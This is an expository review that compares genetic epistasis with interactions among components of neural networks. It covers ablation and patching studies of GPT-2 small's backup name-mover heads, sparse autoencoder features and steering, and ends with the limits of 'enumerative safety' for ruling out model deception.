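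The result depended mainly on the ratio of individuals to possible pairs of loci. The network began to capture epistatic variance once there was one individual for every five pairs, and captured most of it only when individuals outnumbered pairs. With less data, it learned the additive effects and performed about as well as the regression.

| Loci affecting the trait | Possible pairs | Individuals needed to begin | Individuals needed for most of the epistatic variance |
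|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 10 million | 50 million |

The rows apply the rule to round numbers, and the last one extrapolates beyond the simulations. For a human trait with 10,000 loci, this kind of network would need a biobank about twenty times the size of the UK Biobank to begin detecting interactions. Real data would probably require more, since the simulated traits had almost no environmental noise and all variants had frequencies near 0.5.

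With 10,000 individuals and 100 relevant loci, the network lost its whole advantage once the data included about 650 irrelevant ones. Sandler and York recovered some of that advantage by first running a linear model and keeping only the loci with large weights. This filter worked with 750 to 1,000 loci in total but not above 5,000. It would also discard a locus that acts almost entirely through interactions, like the foreign gene cluster in the yeast galactose experiment. Training on several correlated traits at once gave a modest further benefit.

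*Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* tested a different kind of network, based on the attention mechanism of language models. Rijal and colleagues simulated traits with additive effects and four-way interactions for the genomes of the 100,000 yeast offspring from Nguyen Ba and colleagues. When 100 loci affected the trait, the attention model predicted the traits of held-out strains better than an additive regression or one with pairwise terms, especially when epistasis was strong, but this advantage disappeared with 300 loci. There are about 3.9 million possible groups of four among 100 loci and about 331 million among 300, so the same number of strains provides far less information about each group.

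Rijal and colleagues also trained the attention model on the real growth measurements in 18 conditions. It predicted growth better than the additive regression but only about as well as the regression with pairwise terms. The regression had one advantage, because they gave it only the loci that the earlier study had identified as causal, whereas the attention model had to find the relevant loci among 1,164. The attention model's predictions still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the additive model.

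### Why a network may do no better than a sum

**When a network only matches an additive model, there may be few interactions, the data may be unable to reveal them, or the network may have failed to learn them.** Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but other evidence can. Norman and colleagues' data contain thousands of significant interactions, so a lack of interactions cannot fully explain why most networks fail to beat the additive model there. In the yeast data, pairwise terms improve the regression, so the data do reveal some interactions. Researchers can also plant known interactions in simulated data of the same size and noise level. If the network misses those too, its failure on the real data is little evidence that the biology lacks interactions.

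A model that has learned some interactions may gain almost no overall accuracy from them, so the interactions have to be tested directly. *BEND 2.0* (2026) tested AlphaGenome, a network that predicts the effects of DNA mutations, on mutations measured in two different sequence backgrounds. The predicted interactions had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured ones. Removing the interactions, by replacing each pair of predictions with its average, changed the correlation for the mutations' overall effects by only 0.007.

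### Reading interactions from derivatives

One way to do this is to measure how sensitive a network's output is to each input. In Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025), the researchers used simulated traits in which every locus has a value $x_i$ of +1 or −1 and interacts with at most one other locus. If locus $i$ has an additive effect $\beta_i$ and an interaction $\beta_{ij}$ with locus $j$, the derivative of the phenotype $P$ is

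$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \beta_i + \beta_{ij}x_j$$

A network that has learned the trait should have approximately the same derivatives. The full set of derivatives for one input is called the Jacobian. When both variants at locus $j$ are equally common, $x_j$ averages zero, so the average derivative across individuals is $\beta_i$. To find the interaction, the researchers averaged the derivative separately for individuals with each variant at locus $j$. The two averages are $\beta_i + \beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_i - \beta_{ij}$, and half their difference is $\beta_{ij}$.

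At other frequencies the average derivative also includes part of the interaction, as Fisher's average effect does. A researcher can use the variance of the derivative across individuals to pick out candidate loci before testing any pairs, because a locus whose effect differs between individuals must interact with something.

The test used 10,000 individuals with 64 loci. Of the 2,016 possible pairs of loci, 32 interacted. The network predicted all five traits almost perfectly. The average derivatives closely matched the true additive effects, and the estimated interactions closely tracked the true ones but were about 14 per cent too small. The researchers suspect that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, caused this by shrinking interactions more than additive effects.

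They then added enough environmental noise to reduce broad-sense heritability to 0.25. For one trait, additive effects accounted for 20 per cent of the variance, but the network predicted only 15 per cent. Its derivatives still showed a clear relationship between true and estimated interactions, even though its accuracy gave no sign that it had learned any epistasis. The derivatives also showed many small false interactions, which presumably cancelled out the benefit of the real ones.

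Averaging the estimates from 25 networks removed most of the false interactions, but the published code draws new environmental noise for each network, so together the networks had the equivalent of 25 separate measurements of every individual. The average of those measurements would have a heritability of about 0.89. A yeast geneticist can measure a strain 25 times, but a researcher with one measurement per person cannot expect the same improvement from training more networks.

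The method also restricts the network's design. According to Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), multiplying the Jacobian by the input exactly reproduces the output if the network has no constant (bias) terms and uses simple piecewise-linear activation functions. For a transformer, the researcher has to hold some nonlinear steps fixed while taking the derivative. The resulting weights reproduce the output for that input but don't show how the output would change with the input, so averaging them might not recover interactions.

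### Fourier terms and Shapley values

Another approach treats the trained network's outputs as experimental measurements and calculates their background-averaged coefficients. This can reveal interactions of any order, but ten protein sites with twenty possible amino acids each give about $10^{13}$ sequences, too many to run through a large model. If only a few coefficients are large, sparse Fourier methods can find them from a much smaller, carefully chosen set of sequences. Tsui and Aghazadeh used this approach in 2024 to recover higher-order interactions from the outputs of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, as Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026) note in *ORBIT-FMIB*.

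Tsui, Aghazadeh and colleagues have also worked on Shapley values for biological models. After finding the large interaction terms, a researcher can calculate the Shapley values from them without running the model again. But if the model has many moderate interactions instead of a few large ones, the terms and the Shapley values will both be inaccurate.

These coefficients describe the model, which may be wrong about the protein. ESM-2 was trained on natural sequences without fitness measurements, so the interactions it predicts need to be checked experimentally.

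### Third- and fourth-order interactions in protein models

Such a check is possible for GB1, a small protein domain, because biochemists have measured 149,361 of the 160,000 possible variants at four of its sites. In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) trained several small networks on 424 variants with at most two mutations. They calculated the interactions in the networks' predictions and compared them with those in the measurements. The table shows the results for three models, with the networks' scores averaged over 20 training runs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average coefficient.

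| Interaction order | Additive model | Plain network | Network with learned amino-acid vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single mutations) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The plain network explained 14 per cent of the variance among variants with three or four mutations, compared with 11 per cent for the additive model. Those figures give almost no hint that it had recovered about half of the pairwise structure. (The pairwise scores are partly a test of memory, since they depend on variants with one or two mutations, some of which were in the training data.)

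Global nonlinearity may explain how a network trained on single and double mutants could recover some third-order interactions. A network that learns to sum mutation effects and pass the total through a curve also produces some higher-order terms, without learning them separately. Adding one hidden layer to the plain network raised its third-order score by 0.17, and adding two raised it by 0.22, though the deeper networks also had more weights. Fourth-order recovery did not improve significantly.

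The researchers also fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict the measured interactions from a network's activations. One network had a built-in step that combined information from pairs of sites. Pairwise interactions were much easier to read from its first stage than from the same stage of similar networks without that step. But the network with this step predicted fitness no better than the others and recovered no more of the higher-order interactions. Researchers who find interaction information in a layer therefore still have to show that it affects the output.

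In *ORBIT-FMIB*, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues looked for the same GB1 interactions in ESM-2. They trained separate small networks to measure how strongly the activations at each of 31 stages depended on each measured interaction. In the first run, the dependence at the final stage was about 97 per cent of its peak for single and pairwise effects, but only 86 per cent for third- and fourth-order ones. The model seemed to lose higher-order information in its later layers. The gap widened from 11 to 18 percentage points when they removed all the variants with one common amino acid.

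They then repeated the whole measurement, which involved 1,395 small networks, with the same code, data and random seeds. The gap shrank to less than 2 points. When they scored the new networks with a different but equally reasonable choice of comparison pairs, the gap changed sign. Some of the discrepancy may come from hardware, because two types of processor gave different scores for identical inputs in the one case they checked. They concluded that they had no robust evidence either that ESM-2 selectively loses higher-order information or that it retains all orders equally.

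## Removing components of language models one at a time and together

Researchers know unusually well how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a task Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The usual output metric for this task is the logit difference, the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".

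Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that produce it together. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use that information to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name-mover heads make "Mary" less likely.

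### Backup heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had already found the main reason, which is that eight backup name movers contribute little in the intact model but more when the primary ones are missing. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

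| Group | Intact model | Primary name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups replaced 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads replaced slightly more, about 1.16. Some of that 1.16 probably comes from the negative name movers, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them switches from hurting performance on the task to helping it when the name movers are removed.

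To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the backups' outputs at their intact values, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They also compared the effects of joint removals with the summed effects of single removals.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
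| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the heads in either group together has a slightly smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. The joint effect exceeds the sum only when both groups are removed, as in synthetic lethality, although about half of the logit difference remains even then. The effects of removing random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most heads contribute little to this task.

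Removing a single attention head has little effect if the head is irrelevant or if it is a backup that matters only when the primary heads are missing. To separate these cases, conditional co-ablation measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. The change in a head's effect is the sum of its pairwise and higher-order interactions with the removed heads, so the two measurements can reveal a backup unless those interactions cancel.

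The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The evidence from other behaviours is much weaker. Across four kinds of primary heads, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

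### Two directions of patching

Activation patching uses a clean input and a corrupted one. For the indirect object task, the corrupted sentence can contain three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean input but replace one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted input. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted input and patch in the component's activation from the clean input.

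Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that these procedures measure different quantities. Let the first index of $y$ be 1 if the component has its clean activation and 0 if it has its corrupted one, and let the second index describe the rest of the model in the same way. Denoising measures $y_{10} - y_{00}$, the component's pure effect. Noising measures

$$y_{11} - y_{01} = (y_{10} - y_{00}) + (y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}),$$

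which is the pure effect plus the familiar pairwise interaction term. The component's partner in this interaction is everything that bypasses it. A transformer always has such a bypass, because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the pure effect. One name mover has a pure effect of 2.58, the largest of any head, and an interaction of −2.28, so its score under noising is only 0.29 and it ranks twelfth. The nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass the information on have pure effects near zero and positive interactions. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. A researcher who used only noising or only denoising would overlook an important part of the circuit.

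The size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|H\|$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the outputs of the component and its bypass between the two inputs. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the region between the four runs. For example, if the later layers multiply two numbers, and the component moves one from 0 to 2 while the bypass moves the other from 0 to 3, the interaction is 6. Halving both movements reduces it to 1.5. If the later layers add the numbers instead, the interaction is zero however far they move.

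The two directions of patching agree best when the inputs are similar. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the inputs differ by one singular or plural word, the rank correlation between the head scores from the two directions was 0.996. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. The correlation was only 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task where the model must complete a year with a later one.

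Using similar inputs avoids large interactions partly because it hides the effects of some components. When the names are swapped, one name still repeats, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition change less. Four of these heads then drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the names are unrelated. Similarly, a cross between two nearly identical yeast strains would show few interactions because few loci would vary.

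Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below $10^{-5}$ for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable separately, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that performs well on these transformers may therefore fail on a trained model with strong interactions.

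### Ablating more than the circuit does less damage

Let $Y(C)$ be the output after a researcher gives every component in a set $C$ its corrupted activation, with $Y(\emptyset)$ for the clean run. The damage is the sum of the single noising effects plus a term for every larger group:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(M)\big] + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T)$$

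Here $X(T)$ is the Möbius term for the group $T$, measured from the intact system, with its sign reversed so that a positive term means extra damage.

Across 1,000 pairs of indirect object sentences, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects were additive, ablating all the heads would lower it by 6.19, so the interaction is about −2.5. The outside heads shift the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

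This is sign epistasis between two groups of heads, so changing the output scale would not remove it on any sentence that shows both halves of the pattern. It also limits the usual test of a circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. That test measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is intact, so it cannot show what they do when the circuit is damaged.

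Interactions between smaller groups of heads partly match the heads' known roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that supply its information. In every pair, each head mattered less after the other was removed, as with two genes in the same pathway.

The backup heads do not all behave the same way. Four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model, but three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the primary heads are present. Another backup head's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the primary heads are removed, and another changes from hurting task performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The large joint effect that Gong and colleagues measured is for the group as a whole, so it does not show that every backup head compensates.

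### Pairs of weight rows

The two rows of weights in DNABERT-2 interact even more strongly. Removing both raised the prediction error by 2.04, about seventy times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Both rows belong to a fixed set of ten that Tzanakakis and colleagues studied because of their unusually large activations.

The researchers also suppressed many combinations of the ten rows by half and tried to predict the results for 20 combinations left out of the fit. Adding up the effects measured one row at a time explained none of the variance. A regression that gave each row its best additive effect explained 52 per cent, and one with pairwise terms explained 89 per cent. With full removal, the two regressions explained 58 and 79 per cent. So an additive model can predict reasonably well even if the effects of single ablations do not add up.

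Three rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, show how much interactions can vary within a single network.

| Rows removed | Increase in prediction error | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Row 227 | 698.9% | |
| Row 161 | 287.2% | |
| Row 749 | 2.2% | |
| Rows 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| Rows 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| Rows 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Removing row 161 nearly quadruples the error, but removing row 749 as well brings it almost back to normal. The equivalent effect in genetics is suppression, in which a second mutation rescues an organism from the first. Tzanakakis and colleagues do not know the mechanism. Because a programming mistake could produce the same result, they repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical values.

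### Learned features

Heads and weight rows are units that the network's designers chose. If a network computes with features that spread across these units, the effects of removing features might add up more neatly than the effects of removing heads or rows. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Although the features add up in the activations, their effects on the output can still interact because of later layers.

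In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in three language models on six behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, the indirect object task and recall of facts. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one point in the model and removed random subsets of them. They fitted models to 256 subsets and tested them on 128 others.

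An additive model often explained most of the variance. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it typically left about 2 per cent unexplained. Across all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured outputs averaged 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 cases. The interactions between features in these experiments were therefore mostly small corrections to the additive model.

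How well an additive model fits also depends on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that carry the same total information. In the Mistral example, this raised the share the additive model left unexplained from 2 per cent to 12 per cent, and the model fitted the original features better in all 18 cases. This is some evidence that sparse autoencoders find units that act more separately than arbitrary ones. Additive models also usually fitted better in later layers, probably in part because less computation remains between those layers and the output.

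The additive effects in this experiment are averages over backgrounds in which about half of the 16 features are missing, so the good fit does not show that effects measured by removing one feature at a time would add up. The DNABERT-2 rows suggest they may not.

Results for steering are more mixed. A researcher steers a model by adding a direction to its activations, for instance to make its answers shorter. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced that to 39 per cent.

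*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports better results for pairs of directions that control different attributes, such as output language and conciseness. Adding two directions worked reliably when they were nearly at right angles, and less reliably the more aligned they were. Sixteen directions chosen to improve the same exam score may overlap in what they change, which could explain part of the difference between the studies.

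In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends starting with an additive model and adding interactions only if it fails on new interventions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive model explained 98 per cent of the variance in a measure of how strongly the language model refused requests, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve on this. But in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, accurate prediction required an interaction term between the name movers and the negative name movers.

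*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions among the most important neurons for a behaviour, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The total interaction on each prompt was weakly correlated with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects (0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen). The paper concludes that the interactions are noise rather than a consistent correction, which supports ranking neurons by their separate effects. But with 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

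Redundancy can also hide the importance of features. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing one sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it. The autoencoder may split one property among several features, and a model can recover the same information from another word in the text.

### How researchers chose what to test

The largest interactions involve components that researchers had reason to suspect would interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount that Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2 per cent. Heads chosen this way are very likely to interact with the name movers, so their excess damage is weak evidence of how often heads interact in general.

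Gong and colleagues partly address this by choosing a second set of backup heads without removing any heads first. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy names, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of them among the original eight, and these also became more important after the primary heads were removed. This makes it less likely that the backup effect is a product of selection, although they still chose heads with a particular role.

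The rows in DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 come from the extremes of their networks, and Tzanakakis and colleagues present both cases as proof that such interactions exist in single models. They make no claim about how common the interactions are. The feature experiments used random subsets, so they are closer to a random sample, but they cover only the 16 most active features at one position. Less selected sets have so far looked more additive. This matches the results in yeast, where geneticists deleted genes in millions of pairs and saw interactions in about 4 per cent.

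Language model researchers could run a similar screen. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues ablated each head individually on 48 prompts, which took about three seconds in total. At that speed, ablating every pair would take three and a half minutes, and ablating all 487,344 triples would take less than three hours. Ablating all pairs of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 26 hours. None of these studies reports such a screen. It would measure how often heads interact in one behaviour, although estimating small interactions precisely would take more prompts.

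### Large ablations and abnormal states

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Setting a head's output to zero or to its average usually gives it a value it never has in normal use. Patching uses a real activation, but combines it with activations from a different input. An interaction measured this way might reflect how the network breaks instead of how it normally works.

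When Tzanakakis and colleagues suppressed the two DNABERT-2 rows by half instead of removing them, the interaction fell from 2.01 to 0.05. If the network's curvature were roughly constant, halving both changes would reduce the interaction to a quarter, or about 0.50. The actual value is a tenth of that, which suggests that most of the interaction appears only under severe damage. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can cause such damage.

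The backup heads behave differently. When Gong and colleagues reduced the primary name movers' outputs in steps of 25 per cent, the average effect of removing one backup head rose steadily, from 0.047 with the primary heads intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Compensation therefore begins with the first 25 per cent reduction, so it is unlikely to result only from extreme damage.

Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalization. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, so removing a large contribution makes the remaining ones larger. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling at its values from the intact model, the backups retained about 80 per cent of their increase in importance. The other 20 per cent resembles global nonlinearity in proteins, because the rescaling affects every component that still contributes.

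For sparse autoencoder features, Ma and colleagues found that removing half as much of each feature made the effects more additive in eight of nine cases. This agrees with the formula for curvature and distance, and with Hansen's point that an additive model works best over a small range. The evidence is still indirect, because a smaller intervention also makes ordinary interactions smaller.

### Patching, ablation and specificity

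Patching and ablation can disagree even when components do not interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) describes patching a component as measuring the difference between its contributions to two inputs, and ablating it as measuring its whole contribution to one input. Suppose a model adds the contributions of two components and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Each component contributes +3 on one input and −1 on another, so the totals are 6 and −2. On the second input, replacing either component's contribution with its value from the first raises the total to 2 and changes the answer, which suggests that each component controls the answer. Ablating either one raises the total only to −1 and leaves the answer unchanged, which suggests that neither does.

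*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that the effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in five cases from a pretrained model. Such a gap is therefore poor evidence of self-repair unless the researcher has also measured components together.

Ablation can also show that a component is necessary without showing that it is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. With their main method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits share many feed-forward blocks that seem necessary for almost everything the model does. Deleting an essential gene is similarly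 uninformative about a particular trait because it kills the cell.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but less consistent. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples of the same task, compared with 89 per cent of heads and feed-forward blocks.

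## What the genetics record implies for explaining networks by their parts

How much interactions in language models matter depends on what researchers want from an explanation. An approximate sum of effects may be enough to decide which component to study next. But some safety researchers hope for an explanation complete enough to show that a model will never deceive anyone.

### Enumerative safety

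*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the AI company Anthropic's study of very small networks, proposed a way to get such a guarantee. If researchers could identify every feature in a network, they could make statements about all of them at once, and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. A complete list might also reveal "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Superposition is an obstacle because it means researchers cannot list the features by listing the neurons.

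The strongest form of the claim, sometimes called enumerative safety, is that anyone who had listed and understood every feature of a network could rule out dangerous behaviour. Its proposers were more cautious. *Toy Models* calls enumeration a significant step towards such guarantees, and Chris Olah, who helped to found this line of research, calls the idea vague and highly speculative in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He also explains why the goal is so hard. Machine learning normally deals with average performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about its worst performance on any input, including inputs unlike its training data.

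Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argues that researchers need a list of features because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with a model's size. People can't search those states, it argues, unless they break down into independent components that can be understood one at a time. Research on epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, is relevant to that requirement of independence.

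Geneticists obtained complete lists of genes but did not learn from them how the genes work together. They can still predict many traits well by adding up the effects of single variants, but these predictions are right on average and can be badly wrong for particular combinations of variants. By analogy, a list of understood features would not be enough to determine the limits of what a network can do.

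### Did a complete parts list yield mechanisms?

The clearest example is a bacterium described in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016). Clyde Hutchison and colleagues removed every gene they could while keeping the cell alive and growing at a reasonable rate, which left 473 genes. They had built the genome themselves and knew the full sequence of every gene, but they did not know what 149 of them did. For larger organisms, Manrubia and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can predict the phenotype from the microscopic properties of genotypes.

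A defender of enumerative safety can fairly reply that a genome sequence is the wrong comparison, because it lists parts without explaining them. Enumerative safety requires researchers to understand the features as well as list them.

The galactose pathway in yeast is a better test, because biologists had worked out what its main genes do long before the eight-founder cross. Nobody could have predicted from the usual description of *GAL1* as a gene for an enzyme that a foreign version of its cluster would make *GAL3* irrelevant. But once Cromie and colleagues had seen the interaction, existing knowledge of how the pathway's parts connect suggested an explanation. So the genetics record is strong evidence against relying on a list of parts alone, but much weaker evidence against relying on a list that also shows how the parts connect.

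It is also hard to know when a feature has been understood. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods for explaining networks, including sparse autoencoders and some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

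Olah describes a less obvious mistake. An image model may have a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not yet whole dog heads. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activations can still predict accurately whether the image contains a dog's head, so a researcher looking for a dog-head feature would seem to have found one. Similarly, a genetic marker can be mistaken for a causal variant when it only correlates with one nearby.

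### Additive prediction and Lewontin's objection

Additive models predict many traits well in people, yeast and proteins. The evidence from language models is narrower. Sums of individual effects fitted well for small sets of active features but poorly for sixteen steering directions in Llama, and they would fail to predict an effect that occurs only when two rare features are active together. The evidence supports little more than the claim that sums often predict well on average.

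Even where a sum fits well, its terms may not describe causes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin criticized the habit of dividing a trait into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. He argued that we can divide an outcome among its causes only if the causes act separately. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

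He also objected that an analysis of variance mixes up the norm of reaction, which is the phenotype a genotype produces in each environment, with how common each genotype and environment is.

A made-up example shows how much the variance a factor explains can differ from its effect on an individual. Suppose plants of genotype A grow to 30 cm in shade and 50 cm in sun, while plants of genotype B grow to 50 cm in shade and 30 cm in sun. If the two genotypes are equally common and half of each grow in the sun, the average height is 40 cm for both genotypes and in both environments, so neither genotype nor environment alone explains any of the variance. If 90 per cent of each genotype grow in the sun, the averages are 48 cm for A and 32 cm for B, and genotype explains 64 per cent of the variance. The environment still explains none of it, although growing any one plant in sun instead of shade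 would change its height by 20 cm.

An analysis of variance describes only one population under its present conditions. To predict what would happen under new conditions, a biologist needs the norms of reaction. Researchers have persistently made the mistake of treating variance components as evidence of how genes act. Huang and Mackay quote a standard textbook's warning that additive variance does not show that any gene acts additively. They then criticise an earlier yeast study by Bloom and colleagues for inferring little epistasis from the small gap between broad-sense and narrow-sense heritability.

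Neural network researchers can partly answer Lewontin by ablating components at random. The average effects they measure are then causal, because the ablations caused the changes, whereas effects estimated by regression on natural inputs may not be. But an average causal effect still depends on which backgrounds the researchers averaged over. In the example above, a randomised experiment with equal numbers of plants in sun and shade would also show that sunlight has an average effect of zero.

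### Making a phenotype and making a difference

Lewontin's argument is related to the distinction between how a genotype produces a phenotype and how changes in the genotype change the phenotype. For example, genes direct the growth of the human hand, but most differences between people in the number of fingers come from accidents, so genetic variation explains few of them.

Virginie Orgogozo, Baptiste Morizot and Arnaud Martin argue in *The differential view of genotype-phenotype relationships* (2015) that geneticists mostly study differences, and that confusion follows when they talk as if a gene by itself caused a trait. Manrubia and colleagues likewise value genotype-phenotype maps for showing how mutations produce phenotypic variation, including variation that could have arisen but never did.

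Most measurements on networks are also about differences. Patching compares a component's activations on two inputs, so a component that does the same essential work on both will seem to do nothing. Enumerative safety requires an explanation of how the network produces its outputs, because it has to cover inputs that nobody has compared. Collecting more patching effects, however accurate, would not provide that explanation.

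### What a good average can conceal

A short calculation shows how little a good average fit guarantees. Let $r(x)$ be an additive model's error in state $x$, which occurs with probability $p(x)$. If the model explains a fraction $R^2$ of the output's variance $\sigma^2$ and its errors average zero, then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)^2 = (1-R^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

No single term can exceed the sum, so

$$|r(x)| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{p(x)}}.$$

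Suppose the model explains 98 per cent of the variance, as the best additive models of language model features do. For a state that occurs once in a million inputs, the error could be as large as 141 standard deviations. The model would have to explain 99.9999 per cent of the variance to guarantee an error below one standard deviation. Actual errors are usually far below the maximum, and many outputs have a fixed range that keeps errors smaller. But a researcher who knows only the average fit cannot tell which rare states have large errors.

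Large exceptions do occur, as with yeast growth on indoleacetic acid and galactose, and with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

Geneticists found the exceptions in yeast by looking for them. Nearly all the interactions in Bloom and colleagues' cross involved at least one locus with an effect of its own. A researcher studying a neural network could likewise begin with the features that have effects of their own and then test them in pairs.

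That would find many interactions, but it would miss backups that do nothing until another part fails. An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. At the speed of Gong and colleagues' ablations in GPT-2 small, about 48 a second, testing every pair would take one processor about 330 years. Several thousand processors could bring that down to weeks, but testing every group of three would take one processor about 110 million years. Larger models would also run more slowly, and each test would cover only a particular set of prompts.

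### When a list does limit behaviour

A parts list can rule out some dangers. A strain of *Clostridium botulinum* that has lost the gene for botulinum toxin cannot make the toxin, whatever its other genes do. Likewise, if a dangerous behaviour requires a particular feature, and a complete list of the network's features does not include it, the network cannot produce the behaviour. Such dangers have the AND pattern, with at least one part that nothing else can replace.

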